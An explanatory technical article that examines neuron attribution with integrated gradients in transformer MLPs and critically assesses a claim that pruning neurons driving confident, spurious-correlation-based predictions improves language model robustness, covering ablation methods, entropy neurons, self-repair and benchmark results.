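# Neurons that drive confident predictions through spurious correlations in language models: how to find them and whether suppressing them improves robustness

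## Neurons, logits and the claim about spurious correlations

Large language models are neural networks that answer test questions the same way they produce other text, by predicting one piece at a time. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in one dataset but has no stable link to the task. A model that relies on such a pattern can do well on that dataset and badly elsewhere. Some researchers hold that a small share of a model's internal units, its neurons, accounts for much of this reliance. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, call these units "domain-specific mechanism" neurons, or DSM neurons, and argue that removing them makes a model generalise better. Judging that argument requires knowing how a neuron contributes to an answer and what would count as evidence that the contribution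 is spurious.

### From layers to logits

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. At each token position the model keeps a running state, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then computes something from the state at that one position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer ℓ as:

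h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (MLP output)

The neurons sit in the MLP. In Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and most other strong current models, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the MLP is "gated". With the names that PyTorch's *FeedForward* documentation uses for its three weight matrices, the formula is:

MLP(x) = down_proj( act(gate_proj(x)) × up_proj(x) )

Here x is the running state after a rescaling step, and "act" is a fixed function, usually SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The multiplication is entry by entry, and each entry is one neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that Ali and colleagues tested, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

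*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes each neuron as having three weight vectors. Two of them, w_gate and w_in, "read" the running state x, which means the model takes the dot product of each with x. The third, w_out, is what the neuron "writes". The neuron's activation is SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), and the neuron adds w_out multiplied by this activation to the running state. For example, if w_gate · x is 2 and w_in · x is 1, the activation is about 1.76, so the neuron adds 1.76 times w_out. If w_in · x is −1 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. The same neuron can therefore raise an answer's logit on one question and lower it on another.

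After the last layer, the model rescales the state once more and compares it with one vector per token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. Since the state is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token t as its activation times (w_out · u_t), where u_t is the vector for t. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is the letter A, and w_out · u_A is 0.4, the neuron above adds about 0.7 to the logit of A. This formula leaves out the final rescaling, which depends on all contributions at once, and the effect that a neuron in an early layer has on what later layers compute.

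The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by giving each token t the probability exp(z_t), where z_t is its logit, divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. With only two candidates, A at 5 and B at 3, A gets 88%. Adding 10 to both logits leaves A at 88%, because softmax responds only to differences between logits. A neuron can thus raise the top logit without making the model more confident, if it raises the other logits by the same amount. This matters because Ali and colleagues score neurons by the top logit alone.

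A neuron can also change the model's confidence without changing its answer. In a test on 4,000 tokens of text, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*) replaced the activations of last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B with their averages. Replacing one group, the "entropy neurons", changed the spread of the probabilities but hardly ever the top token. These neurons write in directions that barely overlap with the vocabulary vectors. Their output makes the state longer, so the final rescaling shrinks everything and all logits move closer together. Halving the logits in the example, to 2.5 and 1.5, lowers A from 88% to 73% but leaves it the most likely token. A neuron that "drives a confident prediction" may therefore pick the answer or only set the model's confidence in it.

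### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a model sees two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor". But the two sentences contain the same words, and in the usual training data shared words are a good sign of entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked at pairs in MNLI, a large crowdsourced training set, whose second sentence used only words from the first. They found that 2,158 of these pairs were labeled "entailment" and 261 were not. A model that always answered "entailment" would be right on 89% of them without using word order. The exceptions do little to correct this, since 133 of the 261 have a negation in the first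 sentence only, and a model could handle those with a second simple rule.

Word overlap is the spurious correlation here, and it is a property of the data. A model takes a shortcut when it uses word overlap instead of working out who advised whom. A model can ignore a correlation in the data, so finding one in a benchmark does not show that the model exploits it.

An in-distribution test draws its questions from the same source as the training data, so the pattern still holds and the shortcut raises the score. An out-of-distribution test uses data in which the pattern no longer holds. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS. BERT, a leading model of the time that did well on MNLI, scored 0% on swaps like the doctor and the president. Whether a test is out of distribution depends on which data it is compared with. In work on removing neurons, that could be the text used to train the model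 or the adaptation set, the handful of examples that researchers use to choose which neurons to remove.

### Two studies of shortcuts in newer models

BERT is old, and one might hope that scale and better training have dealt with the problem. Two studies from 2025 suggest otherwise.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether models learn to associate a subject with a grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model family, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact (country, genre and so on) had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words gave little hint of the subject. They then asked the models for the same facts in the usual pattern and in another subject's pattern. The table gives accuracy in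 the usual pattern first, then in the other subject's pattern.

| Model | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

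For the antonym column, Shaib and colleagues swapped key words for their opposites, which broke the meaning of the prompt, yet the models still completed the fact at least 90% of the time. Memory for which names go together could explain that result, but not the 0.37 to 0.49 drop in accuracy when the prompt used a foreign grammatical pattern. Grammar alone was not enough either, since accuracy fell to 0.24 or lower when random words filled the right grammatical slots. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of its results.

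The researchers planted this correlation themselves, so the experiment shows that models up to 13 billion parameters readily learn such a shortcut, but not how often they learn one in ordinary training. Shaib and colleagues also tested models without further training, on prompt templates from an instruction dataset called FlanV2. They counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as foreign if the model failed. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted, OLMo-2 7B fell from 0.85 with familiar templates to 0.48 with foreign ones, and GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 0.33. The sorting itself produces some of the drop, because a model that fails on one wording will tend to fail on a near-synonym of it. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because they could not confirm that those models had trained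 on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied model confidence in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. With an adjustable probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small GPT-2-style models on half of these people, then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of new people created by changing a middle name. The new people kept their surnames, so a model could still guess a birthplace from the surname, though it had no fact to recall.

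A good hallucination detector should tell the two groups apart. Wang and colleagues tried several, including measures of the model's uncertainty and a classifier trained on its internal states. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. Teaching the models to answer "I don't know" about people they had not seen did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, the models more often answered when they should have refused, and they recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth that size.

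To test existing models, the team used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model chose the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On this measure, "computer scientist" scores 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, stated confidence and agreement across ten attempts both rose with overlap. In two smaller open models, most detectors did barely better than chance where overlap was highest. Overlap is only a rough measure of spurious correlation, since true answers often share articles with the question too. The experiment with invented surnames gives cleaner evidence.

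Wang and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this. Suppose the label in some region of inputs is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise, so the average label is 0.98. They prove, for a simplified class of models and under technical assumptions, that a model which fits its training examples and still generalises will output close to 0.98 throughout the region, including on unseen inputs. A detector that flags only outputs below a fixed threshold under 0.98 will not flag these inputs. On this account, confident error is a by-product of successful learning, so it may be hard to remove the shortcut without affecting what else the model has learned.

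### From knowledge neurons to pruning

Neither team traced its shortcuts to particular neurons. The idea of doing so combines two older lines of work, one of which looked for shortcuts in the input. In 2021 Mengnan Du and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction, to find the words that BERT-type models relied on as shortcuts.

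The other looked for facts inside the network. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021; conference version 2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues applied integrated gradients to BERT's neurons instead of its input words. For each of 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they scored every neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer. They kept only neurons that scored high across many phrasings of the same fact, reasoning that this would exclude neurons that respond to syntax or to a particular word. About four neurons per fact remained.

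To check them, Dai and colleagues used ablation, which means replacing a unit's output with zero or with its average. Setting the chosen neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons picked only for high activation cut it by just 1.5%. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a unit can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes an important unit look unimportant.

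Pruning permanently ablates parts of a model, usually the least important ones, to make it smaller. Ali and colleagues instead pruned the neurons with the highest scores. Dai and colleagues had scored neurons by how much they support the correct answer, but Ali and colleagues used the answer the model ranks first, whether or not it is correct, and averaged the scores over about ten questions from a benchmark. Pruning raised accuracy on several multiple-choice benchmarks, which they took as a sign that the neurons had been suppressing better reasoning.

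### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis, in the words of Ali and colleagues, is that some neurons "disproportionately drive the maximum logit by exploiting spurious correlations rather than robust reasoning". Together with the case for pruning, it contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the next:

- Some neurons strongly raise the logit of the model's chosen answer.
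- They do so through accidental patterns in a dataset.
- Without them, the model falls back on better reasoning.

The easiest claim to support is that some neurons strongly raise the top logit. In a sum of several hundred thousand terms, some will be larger than others, so a list of high-scoring neurons is expected. The useful evidence comes from ablation. Removing these neurons should lower the chosen answer's logit relative to those of the other answers, and by more than removing the same number of random neurons from the same layer.

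A high score cannot establish whether those neurons work through accidental patterns. On MNLI pairs with full word overlap, a neuron that detects overlap and a neuron that helps work out who did what to whom will both promote "entailment", which is usually the correct answer. Distinguishing them requires inputs where the pattern suggests the wrong answer, such as the swapped doctor and president pair, on which the overlap neuron should still promote "entailment". The varied phrasings used by Dai and colleagues were a partial safeguard of this kind. Averaging over questions from one benchmark provides no such safeguard, because it favours whatever those questions have in common, including the task itself. Researchers can also plant a known pattern in the training data and check whether the method finds the neurons that respond to it.

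If the neurons carry a shortcut that works on a benchmark, removing them should lower accuracy on that benchmark and raise it on data where the pattern fails. Ali and colleagues instead report gains on the same benchmarks that supplied their scoring examples. They argue that the harmful mechanisms come from the model's earlier training and were already a liability on the new task, which may be right. But a model can also gain accuracy without reasoning any better, because it stops favouring option A or answers "yes" more often on a test where most answers are "yes". Supporting the claim about better reasoning would require test data that was not used to choose the neurons and that includes examples where the suspected pattern points to the wrong answer. Accuracy before and after removal would have to be reported separately for those examples and for the ones where the pattern points to the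 right answer.

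## What a neuron attribution score measures

Ali and colleagues rank neurons by an estimate of how much each one raises the model's top logit. If only one neuron changes at a time, the estimate equals the drop in the top logit caused by deleting that neuron. This makes it a fair measure, with some complications, of which neurons drive a prediction, but it doesn't measure whether they do so through spurious correlations.

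### Deriving the score

For a question q, let f(q)_y be the logit of token y. The target is the largest logit in the vocabulary V:

M(q) = max f(q)_y over all y in V

The gradient of M with respect to a weight gives the rate at which M changes when the weight changes slightly. A neuron can contribute a lot and still have a gradient near zero at its current weights, because its effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value. Ali and colleagues use zero as the baseline and vary a neuron's weights. In their experiments, the weights ŵ_j of neuron j are its row of gate_proj, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. They multiply the row by α, let α run from 0 to 1, and define:

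IG(n_j, q) = ŵ_j · ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αŵ_j)/∂w_j dα

In practice, a computer averages the gradient over m evenly spaced values of α. The neuron's final score is the mean of IG(n_j, q) over the adaptation set, which usually has ten questions.

Now let g(α) be the top logit when neuron j alone has its weights scaled by α. By the chain rule, g′(α) = ŵ_j · ∂M(q; αŵ_j)/∂w_j, which is exactly what the formula integrates. The integral of a derivative is the difference between its endpoints, so:

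IG(n_j, q) = g(1) − g(0) = M(full weight) − M(zero weight)

Setting a neuron's row of gate weights to zero deletes the neuron, because the gate then outputs SiLU(0) = 0 and the neuron's activation is zero whatever up_proj contributes.

The neuron in the earlier example, with w_gate · x = 2, w_in · x = 1 and w_out · u_A = 0.4, adds 0.70 to the logit of A. The slope of that logit with respect to α is 0.40 at α = 0, which underestimates the contribution, and 0.87 at α = 1, which overestimates it. The average slope between α = 0 and α = 1 is 0.70, which matches the contribution.

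Ali and colleagues define M as the maximum logit but also describe it as "the logit corresponding to the model's prediction", so they may have fixed the token in advance. If they did not, and deleting a neuron gives another token the highest logit, M(zero weight) is that token's logit, and the score understates how much the original answer's logit fell.

### One neuron at a time or all together

The equations and pseudocode in the paper treat each neuron separately, but the reported running times are too short for that. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ali and colleagues report 4.68 seconds per question for 458,752 neurons. Treating each neuron separately, even with a single value of α, would require about 98,000 gradient computations per second through a model with eight billion parameters, which is far beyond current hardware. Standard software can return the gradients for all weights after one backward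 pass. They most likely scaled many neurons together, either across the whole model or a layer at a time, and read off all the gradients at each step.

Zeroing a neuron's weights in gate_proj, up_proj or down_proj deletes the same neuron, so exact one-at-a-time scores would be identical for all three matrices. A second hint is that when Ali and colleagues tried all three, the resulting accuracy on one benchmark differed by up to 2.8 percentage points, though different random questions could account for some of the difference.

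With joint scaling, the scores of all scaled neurons add up to M(all at full weight) − M(all at zero), but a neuron's score need not match the effect of deleting it. Suppose two neurons can each add one unit to the top logit, but later layers cap their combined contribution at one. Deleting either neuron changes nothing, so each scores 0 when scaled alone. When both are scaled together, they reach the cap at α = ½, and each scores ½. If the combined contribution is instead the product of the two neurons' outputs, joint scaling again gives each neuron ½, even though deleting either one now lowers the logit by a full unit.

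Scaling all layers jointly also means taking gradients in a model whose MLPs contribute almost nothing near α = 0. The model's top token at that point may differ from the one it predicts without scaling.

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) say that existing methods struggle at the neuron level because of computational constraints, and they propose a "static" score that takes less computation. They also separate "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. Most static methods find only value neurons. Integrated gradients can attribute the prediction to both kinds, because the gradient passes through the later layers.

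The rest of this section reads the score as the effect of deleting one neuron, which is the most favourable interpretation.

### Choosing the target

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no". Its logits are 5 for "yes" and 4.5 for "no", and all other tokens together count as one token with a logit of 2. A "format neuron" adds 2 to each answer's logit, as a neuron that responds to the yes-or-no instruction might. A "yes neuron" adds 1 to the "yes" logit only.

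Deleting the format neuron leaves logits of 3 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no", so "yes" still leads by the same margin. Deleting the yes neuron leaves 4 for "yes" and 4.5 for "no", so the answer becomes "no". The table gives each neuron's score, which is the target's value before deletion minus its value after.

| Target | Format neuron | Yes neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "yes" | 2 | 1 |
| Top logit, whichever token has it | 2 | 0.5 |
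| Probability of "yes" in the whole vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Probability of "yes" among the two options | 0 | 0.24 |
| Logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute gap between the two probabilities | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When the target is the top logit, the format neuron scores two to four times as high as the yes neuron, although it has no influence on the choice between "yes" and "no". A method that prunes the highest-scoring neurons would remove the format neuron first. It still scores above zero when the target is a probability over the whole vocabulary, because it helps the model give one of the two permitted answers. Only targets that compare "yes" with "no" directly give it a score of zero.

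Some researchers first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. This removes the credit a neuron gets for raising every logit equally, but it would not help here, because raising the logits of two tokens out of many thousands barely changes the average.

The absolute gap in the last row comes from *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of social bias. It gave BERT-type models sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank. Its method, "integrated gap gradients", uses the absolute difference between the probabilities of two groups, such as "male" and "female", as the target, and scales each neuron's activation from zero in 20 steps. Every neuron that scores at least a fifth of the maximum is then set to zero. In one test on gender and negative adjectives, zeroing these neurons shrank the gap by 23%. Doubling their activations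 widened it by 29%, while changing randomly chosen neurons had very little effect.

Liu and colleagues also ran ordinary integrated gradients separately for each group's word and removed all the neurons that either method found. The next table shows the results for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. A stereotype score of 50 means the model has no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys."

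| RoBERTa | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.46 | 91.70 |
| Neurons from separate scores removed | 53.82 | 30.61 |
| Neurons from gap score removed | 57.43 | 91.39 |

Scoring one output at a time, as Ali and colleagues do, evidently selected neurons that the model needs for ordinary language. The gap score avoided them but reduced bias less. Scoring outputs separately may also have selected more neurons, so the choice of target might not explain the whole difference.

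The gap target can also miss a neuron that decides the answer. In the two-option example, deleting the yes neuron turns a 24-point preference for "yes" into a 23-point preference for "no". The absolute gap changes by only one point, so the neuron scores close to zero. A signed gap would change by 47 points and give the neuron a high score.

A gap measures bias in the sentence about a lonely person because the sentence contains no information about gender, so any preference is unwarranted. But in a reading-comprehension question, the model is supposed to produce a gap between "yes" and "no". Someone has to know in advance which preferences are unwarranted, because this can't be learned from the choice of target.

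### Why the score cannot identify a spurious contribution

One neuron might detect shared words while another helps work out who advised whom. If each adds 1 to the logit of "entailment" on all ten adaptation questions, both score 1. Any other score that depends only on their effect on the output for those questions would also be the same for both neurons.

Adding labels would not solve the problem if word overlap gives the right answer on all ten pairs. If exceptions are as rare as McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI, a random sample of ten full-overlap pairs would contain about one exception on average, with a 32% chance of containing none. The average score would mostly reflect pairs on which the shortcut and sound reasoning give the same answer.

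Labels do help when the model is wrong. A neuron that supports a wrong answer is harmful on that question, whatever pattern it responds to. Dai and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer as their target, so their method would usually give such a neuron a negative score. Its top-logit score would be the same as if it had supported a correct answer.

Before any pruning, Llama 3.1 8B gets 89% on SST2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. In a typical set of ten questions, neurons therefore get credit for supporting the correct answer on about nine. When Ali and colleagues compared ways of choosing the ten, questions the model answered correctly worked at least as well as random ones, and questions it got wrong worked worse. They suggest that correct, confident answers share spurious patterns, while errors have many causes. But correct answers also share a format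 and a task, so the result is equally consistent with the score identifying neurons that support answering in general.

Their method uses labels only later, when they use accuracy on a small labeled set to choose the layer and the fraction of neurons to remove. That search can find a layer where removing the highest-scoring neurons helps, but it can't show which of those neurons were harmful or why.

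### Sign and magnitude

The score used by Ali and colleagues has a sign: positive if the neuron raises the top logit, negative if it lowers it. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, show what can happen without one. They fed models pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". For each neuron they took the average activation over each prompt and computed:

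BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

This discards the direction of the difference. It also ignores w_out, so it doesn't show whether a higher activation makes a stereotyped answer more or less likely. Martra and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In the table, positive numbers mean the model leans towards stereotyped answers about religion, and negative numbers mean it leans against them. "Ambiguous" questions lack the information needed to answer them, while "clear" questions include it.

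| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered bias on ambiguous questions, but removing forty raised it above its original level. In the larger model, removing twenty reversed the direction of the bias on unambiguous questions. Martra and colleagues conclude that the selected sets mix neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that counteract it. This is plausible, but they did not remove random neurons for comparison, so some of the changes in bias may be noise. They contrast their results with earlier work on BERT by Voria and colleagues, who applied integrated gradients to the stereotyped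 word itself. In that work, zeroing the one to three neurons found for each stereotype consistently made the model less confident in the stereotype.

Martra and colleagues also zeroed the highest-scoring neuron in the 1B model, whose score on religion was 32% higher than the runner-up's. The overall BBQ scores hardly changed, which they take as evidence that the rest of the network compensates. A simpler explanation may be that the neuron had little effect on the answers to begin with. A neuron can respond very differently to two prompts without affecting the answer, and BiasScore doesn't measure the effect on the answer.

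Averaging signed scores across questions creates a different problem, because a gated neuron's effect can change direction between questions. A neuron that scores 3 on five questions and -3 on the other five averages zero, so it ranks below a neuron that scores 0.1 on all ten. Format neurons have the same effect on every question, so averaging doesn't lower their scores.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

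An entropy neuron of the kind Stolfo and colleagues found can halve a top logit of 5 without changing the answer. Its top-logit score is then large and negative (2.5 − 5 = −2.5). A neuron that cancels this effect would score +2.5 and look like a strong driver of the prediction. Ali and colleagues cite the work on entropy neurons but do not check whether any of their high-scoring neurons behave this way.

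To confirm that entropy neurons work through the final rescaling, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of single neurons in GPT-2 Small with their averages, once letting the rescaling adjust and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect of the replacement for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the rescaling in GPT-2 models with a fixed constant, using a little extra training to keep the models working. The confidence neurons were inactive in the resulting models. They also measured how much error the rescaling causes in the simple formula for a unit's direct contribution to a logit. For attention heads, the average error was 49% of the size of the true direct effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero once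 the rescaling was removed.

Entropy neurons seem to be useful. When a passage repeats itself, GPT-2 Small becomes very sure of the next word, and one entropy neuron activates more strongly. Stolfo and colleagues held that neuron's activation down to its average from before the repetition, and the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the model's loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong.

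They also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. Unlike entropy neurons, these could shift a model toward one of two answers merely because one word is more common than the other.

Entropy neurons do not fully explain a model's confidence. Base models are known to differ in confidence from versions given further training, such as instruction tuning, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, so something else must account for the difference.

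### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The score compares a neuron at its original activation with the same neuron set to zero. Instead of zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) compared these methods on units inside the attention layers, along with "peak ablation", which replaces a unit's value with its most common one. Ablating a random half of the units in Mistral 7B lowered its next-token accuracy from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean, 48% with zero, and between 18% and 27% with values resampled from random or generated text. All four methods remove the same information, so the extra damage from resampling probably comes from unsuitable values that act as noise in later layers. The zero and mean results are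 close because most of these units have values centred on zero.

For a unit that is not centred on zero, zeroing can do something quite different from removing information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false twin. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on the twin, replacing it with a value v gives a "dose" of:

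λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the twin. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Replacing the activation with 2 gives λ = 0 in both cases. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −2 on a true statement, which overshoots the value for a false one, and λ = +2 on a false statement, which strengthens the existing signal. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes every statement towards "false", which could raise accuracy on a test where most answers are "false".

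Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to find neurons that drive true/false judgments in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They measured each neuron's contribution to the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers, so a format neuron would get no credit. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin. Individual neurons can therefore strongly influence an answer, at least on a simple task. They did not test whether these neurons rely on a sound signal or a spurious one.

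### Self-repair

Deleting a unit also changes what later layers do, which often compensates for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this compensation by comparing the unit's direct contribution to a logit with the actual change after ablation. If an attention head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

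McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts and tracked the logit of the model's top token. When they did this to layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the logit. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit but lowered it less once the output promoting that token was replaced. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, deleting the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

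Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes more than offset the loss, so the model did better without the head. An improvement after deletion alone therefore doesn't show that a component was suppressing better reasoning. Part of the repair came from the final layer normalization. Deleting a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization enlarges the remaining contributions to the logits. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. With zero ablation, removing a head that supported the correct token could even raise that token's logit.

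Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. On their account, some later units oppose the main signal all the time, and their opposition weakens in proportion as the signal does, so nothing switches on after a deletion. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded measurably to the main neurons, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at other doses fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than in the earlier study, though they measured a margin between answers rather than a single logit. Their evidence covers true/false judgments and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, so it may not extend to the noisier behaviour on ordinary text.

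A score based on deleting one unit at a time will miss units that act as backups for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight attention heads in GPT-2 Small that are known to take over when three main heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of deleting each one separated the backups from other heads only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

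The same problem applies to pruning many neurons together. Ali and colleagues remove between 5% and 40% of the neurons in a layer (roughly 700 to 5,700 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B). Two redundant neurons can each score close to zero even if removing both would change the answer. Even exact single-neuron scores would therefore not predict the effect of removing neurons as a group.

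## Benchmark experiments: removing the highest-scoring neurons

The case for DSM neurons has to depend on how models perform after those neurons are pruned. Ali and colleagues pruned four instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on six English benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they report. The gains are probably real, but they are weak evidence about shortcuts because better formatting or a new preference for certain answers could also produce them, and because the comparison with random neurons was probably unfair.

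### Choosing a layer and a share

The method has four steps:

1. Draw ten random examples from the benchmark's training split and turn them into prompts.
2. Score every neuron through its gate_proj weights and average the scores over the examples.
3. Take one layer at a time, rank its neurons, and zero the top 5%, then the top 10%, and so on up to 40%.
4. Measure the accuracy of each pruned model on labeled examples and keep the best combination of layer and share.

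Eight shares in each of 32 layers give 256 candidates. (The pseudocode goes up to 50%, which would give 320.) The final model differs from the original in only one layer.

Ali and colleagues need labels to choose the layer and share for their SST-2 result, so their description of it as achieved "without requiring labeled data" is true only of the scoring. They give two accounts of where the labels come from. In the method section they mention a "held-out validation set", but in the introduction and an appendix they say they used the same ten examples for both scoring and selection. The appendix is more explicit, so the discussion below assumes that the ten examples were used for both.

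Ali and colleagues also interpret the neurons differently depending on the layer. They conclude that the top-scoring neurons support robust reasoning in layers where removing them lowers accuracy, and exploit spurious correlations in layers where removing them raises it. Both kinds of neuron have high scores, and nobody looks at what either kind responds to. The rise in accuracy is therefore the only evidence that a neuron exploited a spurious correlation, so it can't also confirm that interpretation independently.

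### Gains on six benchmarks

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a short passage. SST-5 has film-review sentences like those in SST-2, but rated on a five-point scale. MMLU has four-option, exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The NLI questions are the English part of XNLI, a multilingual inference benchmark. In Balanced COPA, the model chooses which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after pruning.

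| Model | NLI | MMLU | SST-2 | SST-5 | BoolQ | Balanced COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.11 → 63.78 | 44.90 → 49.68 | 88.63 → 93.54 | not reported | 70.52 → 78.12 | 70.80 → 74.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.34 → 61.03 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 48.83 → 50.70 | 75.19 → 82.35 | 88.80 → 95.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.68 → 69.64 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 93.20 → 95.40 |
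| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.66 → 70.45 | 70.17 → 74.59 | 87.61 → 90.36 | 42.53 → 52.85 | 82.04 → 84.43 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

The average gain is 3.7 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain the larger gains. Llama 3.1 gained 7.2 points on BoolQ, which has 3,270 test questions, so the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 0.8 points. The smallest gains are weak evidence by themselves. Qwen's 0.6-point gain on Balanced COPA comes from three questions out of 500, and Llama 2's 0.67-point gain on NLI is about one standard error.

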